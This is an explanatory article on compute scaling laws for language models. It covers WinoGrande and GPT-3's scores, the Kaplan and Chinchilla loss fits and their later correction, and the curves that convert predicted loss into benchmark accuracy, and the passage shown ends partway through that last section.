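# Extrapolating the compute needed for reasoning benchmarks such as WinoGrande, and the argument that returns to scale are sub-linear

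## Loss, benchmark accuracy and what WinoGrande measures

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of increasingly large models, fit a curve relating their results to model size, data or computing power, and extend the curve to models that nobody has built yet. Such curves have become a common way to estimate how much computing power language models, the programs behind chatbots, would need to match people on reasoning tests.

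WinoGrande is one of those tests. Each question is a short sentence with a blank, and common sense should be enough to tell which of two names or objects fills it. WinoGrande is a useful example because in 2020 OpenAI published scores for eight versions of its GPT-3 model, from very small to very large, which makes the trend easy to extrapolate. The trend is also the basis for an argument against scaling, since each further point of accuracy takes much more computing power than the one before.

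### Prediction, loss and training compute

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word or part of one, and an English word averages roughly 1.4 tokens, according to *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an online essay that projected GPT-3's test scores to larger models. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this over billions of tokens.

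Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the losses would be 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and their average, the cross-entropy per token, would be 2.53. The third token accounts for about 60% of the total. Raising e to the power of 2.53 gives about 12.6, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among 12 or 13 tokens. The fourth-smallest GPT-3 model has a loss of about 2.2, which corresponds to choosing evenly among about nine tokens.

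Researchers measure loss on text that was not in the model's training data, and lower is better. Loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is the irreducible loss. The rest is the reducible loss, which training can remove.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. They give a simple way of counting in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so the total is six operations per parameter per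 token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, that is 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another and typically adds less than 10%. The formula holds for dense transformers, the common design that uses every parameter for every token.

### Testing a model that only predicts text

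Loss matters to users only indirectly, because they notice what a model can do. Researchers usually measure this by downstream accuracy, the share of items a model gets right on a benchmark it was not directly trained to solve. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no worked examples (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens it can take in at once, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The model's parameters stay fixed in all three tests. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on thousands of labelled questions of the same kind, which usually raises the score but makes it a weaker measure of what the model could do beforehand.

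WinoGrande offers two answers per question, so a model that picks answers at random scores about 50%. A model that solves a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score about *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. On this assumption, a model that scores 75% solves only half the questions. Forecasters therefore often convert scores to normalised accuracy, which sets chance performance to 0 and the assumed maximum to 1.

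### From the Winograd schema to WinoGrande

In 2011 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. Its questions come in pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. When "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar alone doesn't determine the answer, and a system that ignores the changed word will give the same answer to both questions and get exactly one right. Experts wrote 273 such questions by hand.

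By 2019 language models had reached around 90% on variants of the Winograd Schema Challenge, but few people believed they had acquired common sense. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the wording of the questions gave away the answers. Earlier work had found that word association alone might solve 13.5% of the original set. A related collection contains a sentence in which lions eat zebras because "they" are predators. A model can work out that "they" refers to the lions by associating "predators" with "lions", without understanding the scene.

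They responded by building a much larger set of questions and filtering it. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write pairs of sentences of 15 to 30 words that overlapped by at least 70%. To prevent repetition, they required each pair to contain a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. About half the pairs were meant to involve two people of the same gender with contrasting traits, and the rest physical objects. Three other workers then checked each of the resulting 77,000 questions. A question was kept only if most of them chose the intended answer, they found it unambiguous, and the words right next to the pronoun did not give away the answer. About 53,000 questions, or 68%, passed.

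Human checkers cannot see patterns that run across thousands of questions, so Sakaguchi and colleagues added an algorithm called AFLITE. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model of 2019, on 6,000 of the questions, and throw those questions away.
2. Use that model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 embeddings, and have each one guess the answers to the questions it did not see.
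4. Among the questions that at least 75% of these guesses got right, delete the 500 easiest. Repeat until a round finds fewer than 500 to delete.

A linear classifier cannot do much reasoning, so if it can answer a question from the embedding, the wording probably reveals the answer. AFLITE deleted a pair about a monkey that loved the balls and ignored the blocks because "he found them exciting" (or, in the twin, "dull"). The solver needs only to match the positive word with the thing the monkey loved. AFLITE kept a pair that begins "Robert woke up at 9:00am while Samuel woke up at 6:00am", in which the reader must work out who had less time to get ready for school.

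The filter left 12,282 questions, which the team divided into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for testing. It then added the deleted questions back to the training portion only, which brought the total to 43,972. Because the team filtered questions one at a time, many lost their twins, and with them the built-in check against answering by association. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the unpaired share at about a third, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a critical review of this line of work, puts it at slightly more than half. The review adds that many of the filtered sentences do not meet the original criteria for a Winograd schema.

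Humans score 94.0% on the test questions, based on the majority vote of three crowd workers per question. If the three made mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 85% of the time for the vote to reach 94%. Their mistakes are surely not independent, since some questions are odd, so the typical worker's accuracy is probably between 85% and 94%. Anyone who marks 94% as "human level" on a graph is using a three-person vote as the standard, rather than one person's accuracy.

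The best model at release was RoBERTa, which scored 79.1% after fine-tuning on all 40,938 training questions. When it saw only the words from just before the blank to the end of the sentence, it fell to 50.0%, which is chance level, so the filter had removed the crudest shortcuts. The paper also contains what may be the first extrapolation on this benchmark. RoBERTa scored 50.4% with 160 training questions, then 58.6%, 67.6%, 74.7% and 79.1% with each quadrupling of the training set. Extending that curve, the researchers estimated that a similar model would need over 118,000 questions to match people. The successive gains were 8.2, 9.0, 7.1 and 4.4 points, so the curve was already flattening.

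### GPT-3's eight scores

A year later Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave every one of them 300 billion tokens of text, so parameters are the main thing that varies. To test a model on WinoGrande, they filled the blank with each option in turn and compared how probable the rest of the sentence then became. One question concerns Johnny, who prefers fruits to vegetables on his new keto diet "because the ___ are saccharine". If "are saccharine" is likelier after "fruits" than after "vegetables", the model scores a point. (Fruit is an odd choice for a keto diet. Crowd workers write like that, and the noise is part of the benchmark.)

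The few-shot tests used 50 solved examples. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 52.0 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 52.1 | 53.0 | 52.6 |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 57.4 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 58.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 62.3 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
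| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.4 |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 67.9 | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 |

These are scores on the 1,267 validation questions. The answers to the test questions are not public, and *WinoWhat* (2025), a re-examination of the benchmark, notes that most later work also reports validation scores. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the two smallest models are hard to distinguish from random guessing.

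Worked examples don't help the small models, but they raise the largest model's score by 7.5 points, to 77.7%. That only matched the fine-tuned RoBERTa of the year before, which took about one seventy-fourth of the compute to pretrain. The compute needed for 80% on WinoGrande therefore depends on whether the model may be fine-tuned on the task first, and most extrapolations concern models that are not fine-tuned.

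### Reading a logarithmic axis

The largest GPT-3 model took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. If the largest were plotted at the end of an ordinary axis one metre long, the other seven models would all fall within the first 7.5 centimetres. Researchers instead use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10²¹ to 10²² is as long as the step from 10²² to 10²³. Each of these steps is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

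A straight line on a graph with accuracy on an ordinary vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal one has the formula

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

where *b* is the number of points gained per tenfold increase. A line through the smallest and largest few-shot scores gives *b* = 8.4. Ten more points then cost 10^(10/8.4), or about 15.5, times the compute, wherever on the line one starts. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the bill by 15.5, and going on to 70% multiplies it by 15.5 again, 240 times in all. The line looks like steady progress, and the bill grows exponentially. This is a case of sub-linear returns, in which multiplying the input by some number multiplies the chosen measure of output by less than that number.

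It is less clear than the graphs suggest whether GPT-3's points lie on a line. The few-shot score rises by 9.3 points per order of magnitude of compute up to 13 billion parameters, and by 6.8 from there to 175 billion. Sampling noise could explain most of that difference, but it does not easily explain the drop in the zero-shot slope from 7.9 points to 2.0. The same eight models, tested on the same questions, therefore give a nearly straight line with few-shot prompts and a flattening one with zero-shot prompts.

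Because the models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, they were also not compute-optimal; a different split between parameters and tokens would have given a lower loss for the same compute. For that reason, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* relates accuracy to loss rather than to model size, and then predicts the loss of larger models from scaling laws. Loss follows a much more regular trend than accuracy. Brown and colleagues found that, on log-log axes, loss stayed close to a straight line for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the earlier measurements.

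People immediately drew opposite conclusions from such graphs. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 and its implications, judged by eye that WinoGrande "would fall by 10t parameters", about 57 times GPT-3's size. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had looked at another language benchmark, where doubling model size had added 1.5 points, and argued that further orders of magnitude of hardware and data were not the way forward. Extending a straight line is not enough to settle the disagreement. Starting from 77.7%, the overall few-shot slope reaches the human score of 94% with about 90 times GPT-3's compute, while the slope of the last step alone requires about 250 times. The remaining questions are how much compute the more careful fits imply, and what it means for reaching human-level understanding by scaling if each gain continues to require a constant multiple of compute or worse.

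## Fitting loss to model size, data and compute

The more careful fits start with loss, which follows a smoother trend than accuracy. They also start with small models, because a laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

### From a ladder of small models to a forecast

Researchers call the series of small models used for a fit a "ladder". Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set the pattern by training transformers of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They first checked which features of a model they could ignore, and found that shape mattered very little. A network with six wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A formula can therefore describe a model by its total number of parameters.

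A ladder has to vary both model size and data to separate their effects. One common design fixes several compute budgets and trains models of many sizes at each, giving smaller models more tokens so that every run in a group uses the same compute. Plotting loss against model size for each budget then gives a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point marks the best size for that budget. The runs on either side deliberately use too many or too few tokens for their model size. For example, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, from the 2026 Delphi ladder, was trained on about as many tokens as it has parameters.

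Next, the researchers choose a formula and use a program to adjust its coefficients so that the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. Many measure closeness with the Huber function, which penalizes small errors by their square but large errors only in proportion to their size, so a single failed run has less influence on the fitted curve. Finally, they predict the loss of a model larger than any used in the fit, then train that model to check the prediction. Only this last step tests the extrapolation, since a formula can fit every small model and still mispredict the loss of larger ones.

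### Kaplan's power laws and the point where they cross

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss (L) followed a power law in each resource, as long as the other resources were not holding the model back. With N for parameters, D for tokens and C for compute, the laws are:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, with C in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

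The exponents determine how much the loss falls with scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies it by 0.89, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The large constants depend on tokenization, so they have no deeper meaning.

The compute law assumes the best split between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the model should be more than five times as large and train on less than twice as many tokens. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because the exponent relating loss to data is larger than the one relating loss to parameters. Kaplan and colleagues explained that larger models learn more from each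 token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

These formulas have no irreducible loss, so the loss they predict approaches zero as scale grows. They contradict each other well before it gets there. The law in D gives the lowest loss that D tokens allow, however large the model. Under the recommended split, the number of tokens grows so slowly that this limit falls only as about C^−0.03, while the compute law falls as C^−0.05. The compute law starts above the limit but eventually crosses it, and from then on predicts a loss lower than the data allows.

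Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. A small change in the fit can move the crossing that far. The paper gives the number of tokens as 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 in one place and as 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 in another. The first formula puts the crossing at about 10⁵ petaflop-days and the second at about 10⁴.

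They concluded that their laws must break down at or before the crossing. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. The crossing was many orders of magnitude beyond their own models, but later that year GPT-3 was trained with more than a third of the compute at which they had placed it.

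### Chinchilla and the irreducible loss

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a formula with an explicit irreducible loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on limited data. The published fit is

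L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best use of a budget follows from this formula and the rule C = 6ND. For a fixed C, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), which leaves N as the only choice. A larger N shrinks the penalty for size but raises the penalty for data. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, in other words, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

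N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula, both penalties turn out to be proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and so is their sum, the reducible loss. With 0.34 and 0.28 the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore leaves about 70% of the reducible loss.

Take the budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, which was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP:

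1. C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², and G is 1.34.
2. N is 1.34 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.452, or about 32 billion parameters.
3. D is 9.6 × 10²² divided by 32 billion, or about 3.0 trillion tokens.
4. The loss is 1.69 + 0.11 + 0.13, or 1.93.

The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the reducible loss comes from the data term.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size without the formula, using the training curves and the lowest points of the fixed-compute loss curves. These two methods found that the best size grows as C^0.50 and C^0.49, and is close to 70 billion parameters for Gopher's budget. They trained a model of that size, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of texts, and scored 74.9% zero-shot on WinoGrande, compared with Gopher's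 70.1%. Gopher had scored no higher than GPT-3 (70.2%) despite having 105 billion more parameters, whereas dividing Gopher's compute differently between parameters and tokens raised the score by almost five points.

This is a less decisive test of the formula than it looks. The team had only two comparable runs at that scale, and it had also switched to a better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, within 0.01 of its prediction for the 32-billion-parameter model in the example. With the same compute, a model twice the best size can have almost the same loss as one of the best size. A fit can therefore predict loss well but estimate the best size poorly.

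### Why the two papers disagreed

At 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of over 20 trillion parameters trained on less than a trillion tokens, while Hoffmann's gives hundreds of billions of parameters and tens of trillions of tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Training programs lower it gradually on a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models and took losses from points along the way. A model partway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. These losses therefore understated how well models do with fewer than 130 billion tokens, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Kaplan and colleagues had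 found that the schedule had little effect, but they checked this at convergence, and compute-optimal runs stop well before that.

The papers' estimates also differ because they used models of different sizes. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had over 500 million. The best achievable loss does not follow an exactly straight line on log-log axes, so a line fitted to the smallest models gives a different best size from one fitted to larger models. The papers also count parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers and makes up much of a very small model, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. Hoffmann's team compared two models trained with 10²¹ FLOP, and the one with 2.80 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, reached a lower loss than the one with 4.74 billion,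 close to Kaplan's.

The compute exponents, 0.05 and 0.154, differ because Kaplan's applies to the whole loss and Hoffmann's only to the reducible part. On Hoffmann's formula, a compute-optimal model at 10²⁰ FLOP has a loss of 2.60, of which 0.91 is reducible. The whole loss then falls with an exponent of 0.154 × 0.91/2.60, or 0.054, which is close to Kaplan's figure. At Gopher's budget, this exponent has dropped to 0.019. A straight line fitted around 10²⁰ FLOP and extended to 10²⁶ would predict a loss of 1.24, which is below the formula's minimum of 1.69. The formula itself predicts 1.80.

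### What the replication corrected

Hoffmann's formula had a problem of its own. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla had 20 and the paper's other two methods agreed with 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to discover why. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a published graph, turning the position and colour of each dot into a model size, a compute budget and a loss accurate to about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs, of which they set aside five outliers, and the refitted formula was

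L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

They found two errors. The first was that the published text rounded the data exponent to 0.28, while comments in the paper's source files gave it as 0.2849. For a typical run of 10¹¹ tokens, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13%. It also explains why the example above gives 32 billion parameters, while the paper's own figure from the formula is 40 billion.

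The second mistake was that Hoffmann's team had the fitting program average the prediction errors over all runs instead of adding them up. This made the values so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The mistake also explained the implausibly narrow confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs.

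The published coefficients of the two formulas lead to these predictions:

| Compute (FLOP) | Formula | Best model size | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ | Original | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 1.93 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ | Refit | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.97 |
| 10²⁶ | Original | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.80 |
| 10²⁶ | Refit | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 1.88 |

The refit gives almost exactly the model that DeepMind built, and it agrees fairly well with newer evidence from the Delphi ladder. The ladder's largest model, which *Delphi-25B-SimpleRL-Math* describes as compute-optimal for 10²³ FLOP, has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. For that budget, the refit gives 29 billion parameters and about 570 billion tokens, while the original fit gives 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Delphi uses different text and a different optimiser,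 so some of the agreement may be luck.

The correction affects extrapolations from GPT-3's scores because GPT-3 was far from compute-optimal. A compute-optimal model would have needed about a third of GPT-3's compute to reach the same loss under the original formula, and about 60% under the refit. The choice of formula alone therefore changes GPT-3's position on a compute-optimal axis by almost a factor of two.

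Other parts of the procedure are also slightly biased. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that fitting a parabola to each valley, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, gives a wrong answer even on noise-free artificial data. On published data from Meta's Llama 3, the bias leads to a model that is too small, an error equivalent to 6.5% of a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute is expensive, but the error is minor for a forecast that spans several orders of magnitude.

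### Small errors over six orders of magnitude

Suppose someone fits loss using models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, then predicts the loss at 10²⁶ FLOP. A fitted exponent of 0.154 implies that 12% of the reducible loss at 10²⁰ FLOP will remain. If the true exponent is 0.144, 14% will remain, and the prediction is off by less than 0.02, an acceptable error for estimating loss.

Forecasters usually work in the opposite direction, estimating how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, and the same error in the exponent matters more there. With an exponent of 0.144, reaching the same reducible loss takes 10^6.42 times the starting compute instead of 10⁶, or 2.6 times as much. With 0.164, it takes less than half the 10⁶ figure. An error of 0.01 is quite possible, since the standard errors of α and β in the refit are both about 0.02.

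The irreducible loss is a bigger problem. Under the original formula, reaching a loss of 1.80 takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, but in the refit the irreducible loss is 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, so no amount of compute can reach 1.80. Both formulas describe roughly the same experiments. At the scales where researchers have data, a higher irreducible loss with a larger exponent predicts much the same results as a lower one with a smaller exponent, and the difference only becomes clear at larger scales.

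*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) proposes an algorithm to show this uncertainty. It searches all the coefficients that fit the data almost as well as the best ones and finds the highest loss that any of them predicts for the target. Forecasts of required compute should include a range of this kind, but few published ones do.

### How far loss fits have held

The Kaplan and Chinchilla fits are now mainly of historical interest, but recent work supports including an irreducible loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted five small models from Pythia, a family of open models, and used the fits to predict the loss of larger ones. A power law without an irreducible loss predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding the term cut the average error from 22% to 6% on one version of the family, and from 22% to 10% on another. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, which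 covers Delphi models further trained on mathematics, likewise warns that a straight line on log-log axes predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

Delphi also provides the longest-range public test of a language-model fit. In May 2026 Held, working with the open Marin project, reported that Delphi's scaling laws had held at about 300 times the compute used to fit them. Delphi avoids the flaw that Hoffmann and colleagues found in Kaplan's work because all its models share one recipe for setting the learning rate and batch size. *Meta Models* (2026) later compared several forecasting methods on the same series of models. It fitted them to 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and tested them on seven larger runs, the largest of which used 10²³ FLOP, or 333 times the compute of the largest fitting run. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average.

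On Hoffmann's curve, going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.13, so a miss of 0.018 is equivalent to changing compute by roughly 40%. The conversion is rough because Delphi measures loss on different text. The result is still impressive for a forecast two and a half orders of magnitude beyond its data.

Good data alone did not guarantee accurate predictions, however. When *Meta Models* fitted a standard Chinchilla formula to the same 81 runs, the average miss was 0.149, or more than an order of magnitude of compute by the same conversion. The best method in the comparison used a machine-learning model to correct the Chinchilla fit. It missed by 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³, so even its error grew with distance. The ladder has only one run at 10²³, so it is hard to tell how much of that last miss is chance. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law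 with Neural Ansatz* (2026), the miss was in the opposite direction from Pythia's, with a Chinchilla-style baseline predicting too high a loss at the largest size tested, about a billion parameters.

Forecasts are most convincing when researchers publish them before the training run. Marin registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, and its actual loss was lower, according to Liang (2026) in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 16 billion out of 129 billion. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models trained on particle-physics data, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute. All five came within 0.7% of the predicted loss, which suggests that the regularity is not limited to text.

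These are good results, but they don't extend to the largest training budgets. The largest Delphi run used about a third of GPT-3's compute, and the Llama 3 budget mentioned above was 380 times that of the Delphi run. Most of the tests also used models trained on each piece of text only once. Bryant and Liu (2026) note in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the Chinchilla formula was designed for that situation, and it may fail when developers don't have enough text and have to repeat it.

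A forecast also assumes that the training method stays the same. Researchers had generally believed that better architectures lower the whole curve without changing its exponent. Muon, a newer optimiser, is an improvement of this kind and saves about 40% of compute at every scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues argue in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) that the exponent can change too. Their best design adds layers partway through training. They fitted a separate compute-optimal recipe for each architecture to rule out badly scaled training settings as the cause of the difference in exponents.

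At 10²⁰ FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the same loss. At 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, the factor was 1.8, and the growing model's loss matched the prediction. Chen and colleagues project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the irreducible loss is the same for both designs, this rise corresponds to an exponent only about 5% larger for the growing model, for example 0.162 instead of 0.154.

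They also report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about one-twentieth of the compute. Growth accounts for only a factor of 1.8 of that saving, measured against a standard transformer trained on the same data. The rest presumably comes from better data and training methods since 2020. The projected factor of 2.7 applies at a scale more than 8,000 times beyond the largest model that Chen and colleagues trained, a much longer extrapolation than any of the public tests has checked.

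## Converting predicted loss into benchmark accuracy

Forecasters need a second formula, called a link, to convert a model's predicted loss into its accuracy on WinoGrande. They fit the link to models for which they have measured both. Some leave out loss and fit accuracy to training compute directly. Either way, they have to choose the shape of a curve, and shapes that give similar results for existing models can produce widely different predictions for larger ones.

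### Allowing for guesses and bad questions

Most methods first convert the score to normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

With a ceiling of 100%, GPT-3's few-shot score of 77.7% on WinoGrande becomes 27.7/50, or 55%.

Chance accuracy is not always one divided by the number of options. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for some benchmarks by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. These models score 29% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. On the harder ARC-Challenge, they score 21.5%, which is worse than guessing. For WinoGrande, the paper simply uses 50%.

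The ceiling is harder to set because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, so even a perfect reasoner would lose points. Above some score, called the benchmark's noise ceiling, these flaws make it impossible to tell systems apart. Setting WinoGrande's ceiling at the human score of 94%, rather than 100%, raises GPT-3's normalised score from 55% to 63% (27.7/44). The difference is small for GPT-3 but very large for models close to the ceiling.

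Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gain per tenfold increase in compute must eventually shrink towards zero, even if the model keeps improving steadily by some other measure. For example, a model that starts at 80% and halves its errors with every tenfold increase gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. GPT-3 had 22.3 points left to gain. The straight line through its smallest and largest few-shot scores reaches 100% at about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and predicts 108% with ten times more compute.

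### Three curves through two points

The simplest links relate accuracy to the logarithm of compute (C):

- Linear: accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(C)
- Logistic: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(C), where *p* is normalised accuracy
- Power law in the error rate: 1 − accuracy = *k* × C^−α

The linear link is the straight line from the discussion of GPT-3's scores. With the logistic link, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the same factor. This gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest at *p* = 0.5, or a raw score of 75% on WinoGrande. With the power law, each tenfold increase cuts the error rate by the same proportion. (Lukas Finnveden used linear and S-shaped curves in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.)

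Extending each curve from the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to the human score of 94% shows how much the choice of curve matters. GPT-3 scored 77.7% with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 scored 87.5% with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the figure. That is about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3 used, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more.

With the straight line, accuracy rises 9.8 points over 1.8 orders of magnitude, or 5.4 points per order of magnitude, so the remaining 6.5 points need another 1.2 orders of magnitude. With the logistic curve, the normalised scores of 55.4%, 75% and 88% correspond to odds of 1.24, 3 and 7.33. The odds grow by a slightly larger ratio in the second step than in the first, so the second step takes slightly more than another 1.8 orders of magnitude. With the power law, the error rate fell from 22.3% to 12.5%, a factor of 1.8, and has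 to fall by a further factor of 2.1 to reach 6%.

| Curve | Quantity that changes steadily | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | At 94% | Further orders of magnitude | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Accuracy | 77.7% | 87.5% | 94% | 1.2 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Logistic, 50% to 100% | Log of the odds | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.99 | 1.8 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Power law in error | Log of the error rate | −1.50 | −2.08 | −2.81 | 2.3 | 4 × 10²⁷ |

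All three curves pass exactly through both points, yet the compute they give for 94% differs by a factor of 12.

This illustrates the method, but it can't support a forecast, because it uses only two points and OpenAI changed more than the amount of compute between the two models. The 9.8-point gain therefore doesn't measure the effect of compute alone. GPT-4's compute is also uncertain. If it was half the estimate, the power law gives 1.9 further orders of magnitude, and if it was double, 2.7. On 1,267 questions, a score of 87.5% has a standard error of 0.9 points, and moving GPT-4's score by that much in either direction changes the straight-line estimate from 1.2 orders of magnitude to 0.9 or 1.5.

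The assumed ceiling has a larger effect than any of these. If flaws in 5% of the questions cap scores at 95%, the logistic curve reaches the target after 3.4 further orders of magnitude instead of 1.8. If the ceiling is 94% or lower, the curve never reaches the target.

Extending the three curves down to the smaller GPT-3 models gives a rough check on them, and none fits the whole range. The model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.1%. At its compute, the straight line predicts 66%, the logistic curve 65% and the power law 56%, so the power law comes closest. But for the smallest GPT-3 model, the power law predicts 39%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

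### From loss to average error

Two points can't show which curve is right, so researchers train many models with the same recipe. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. Developers now often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal because a small model is cheaper to run, so a forecast has to cover these over-trained models too.

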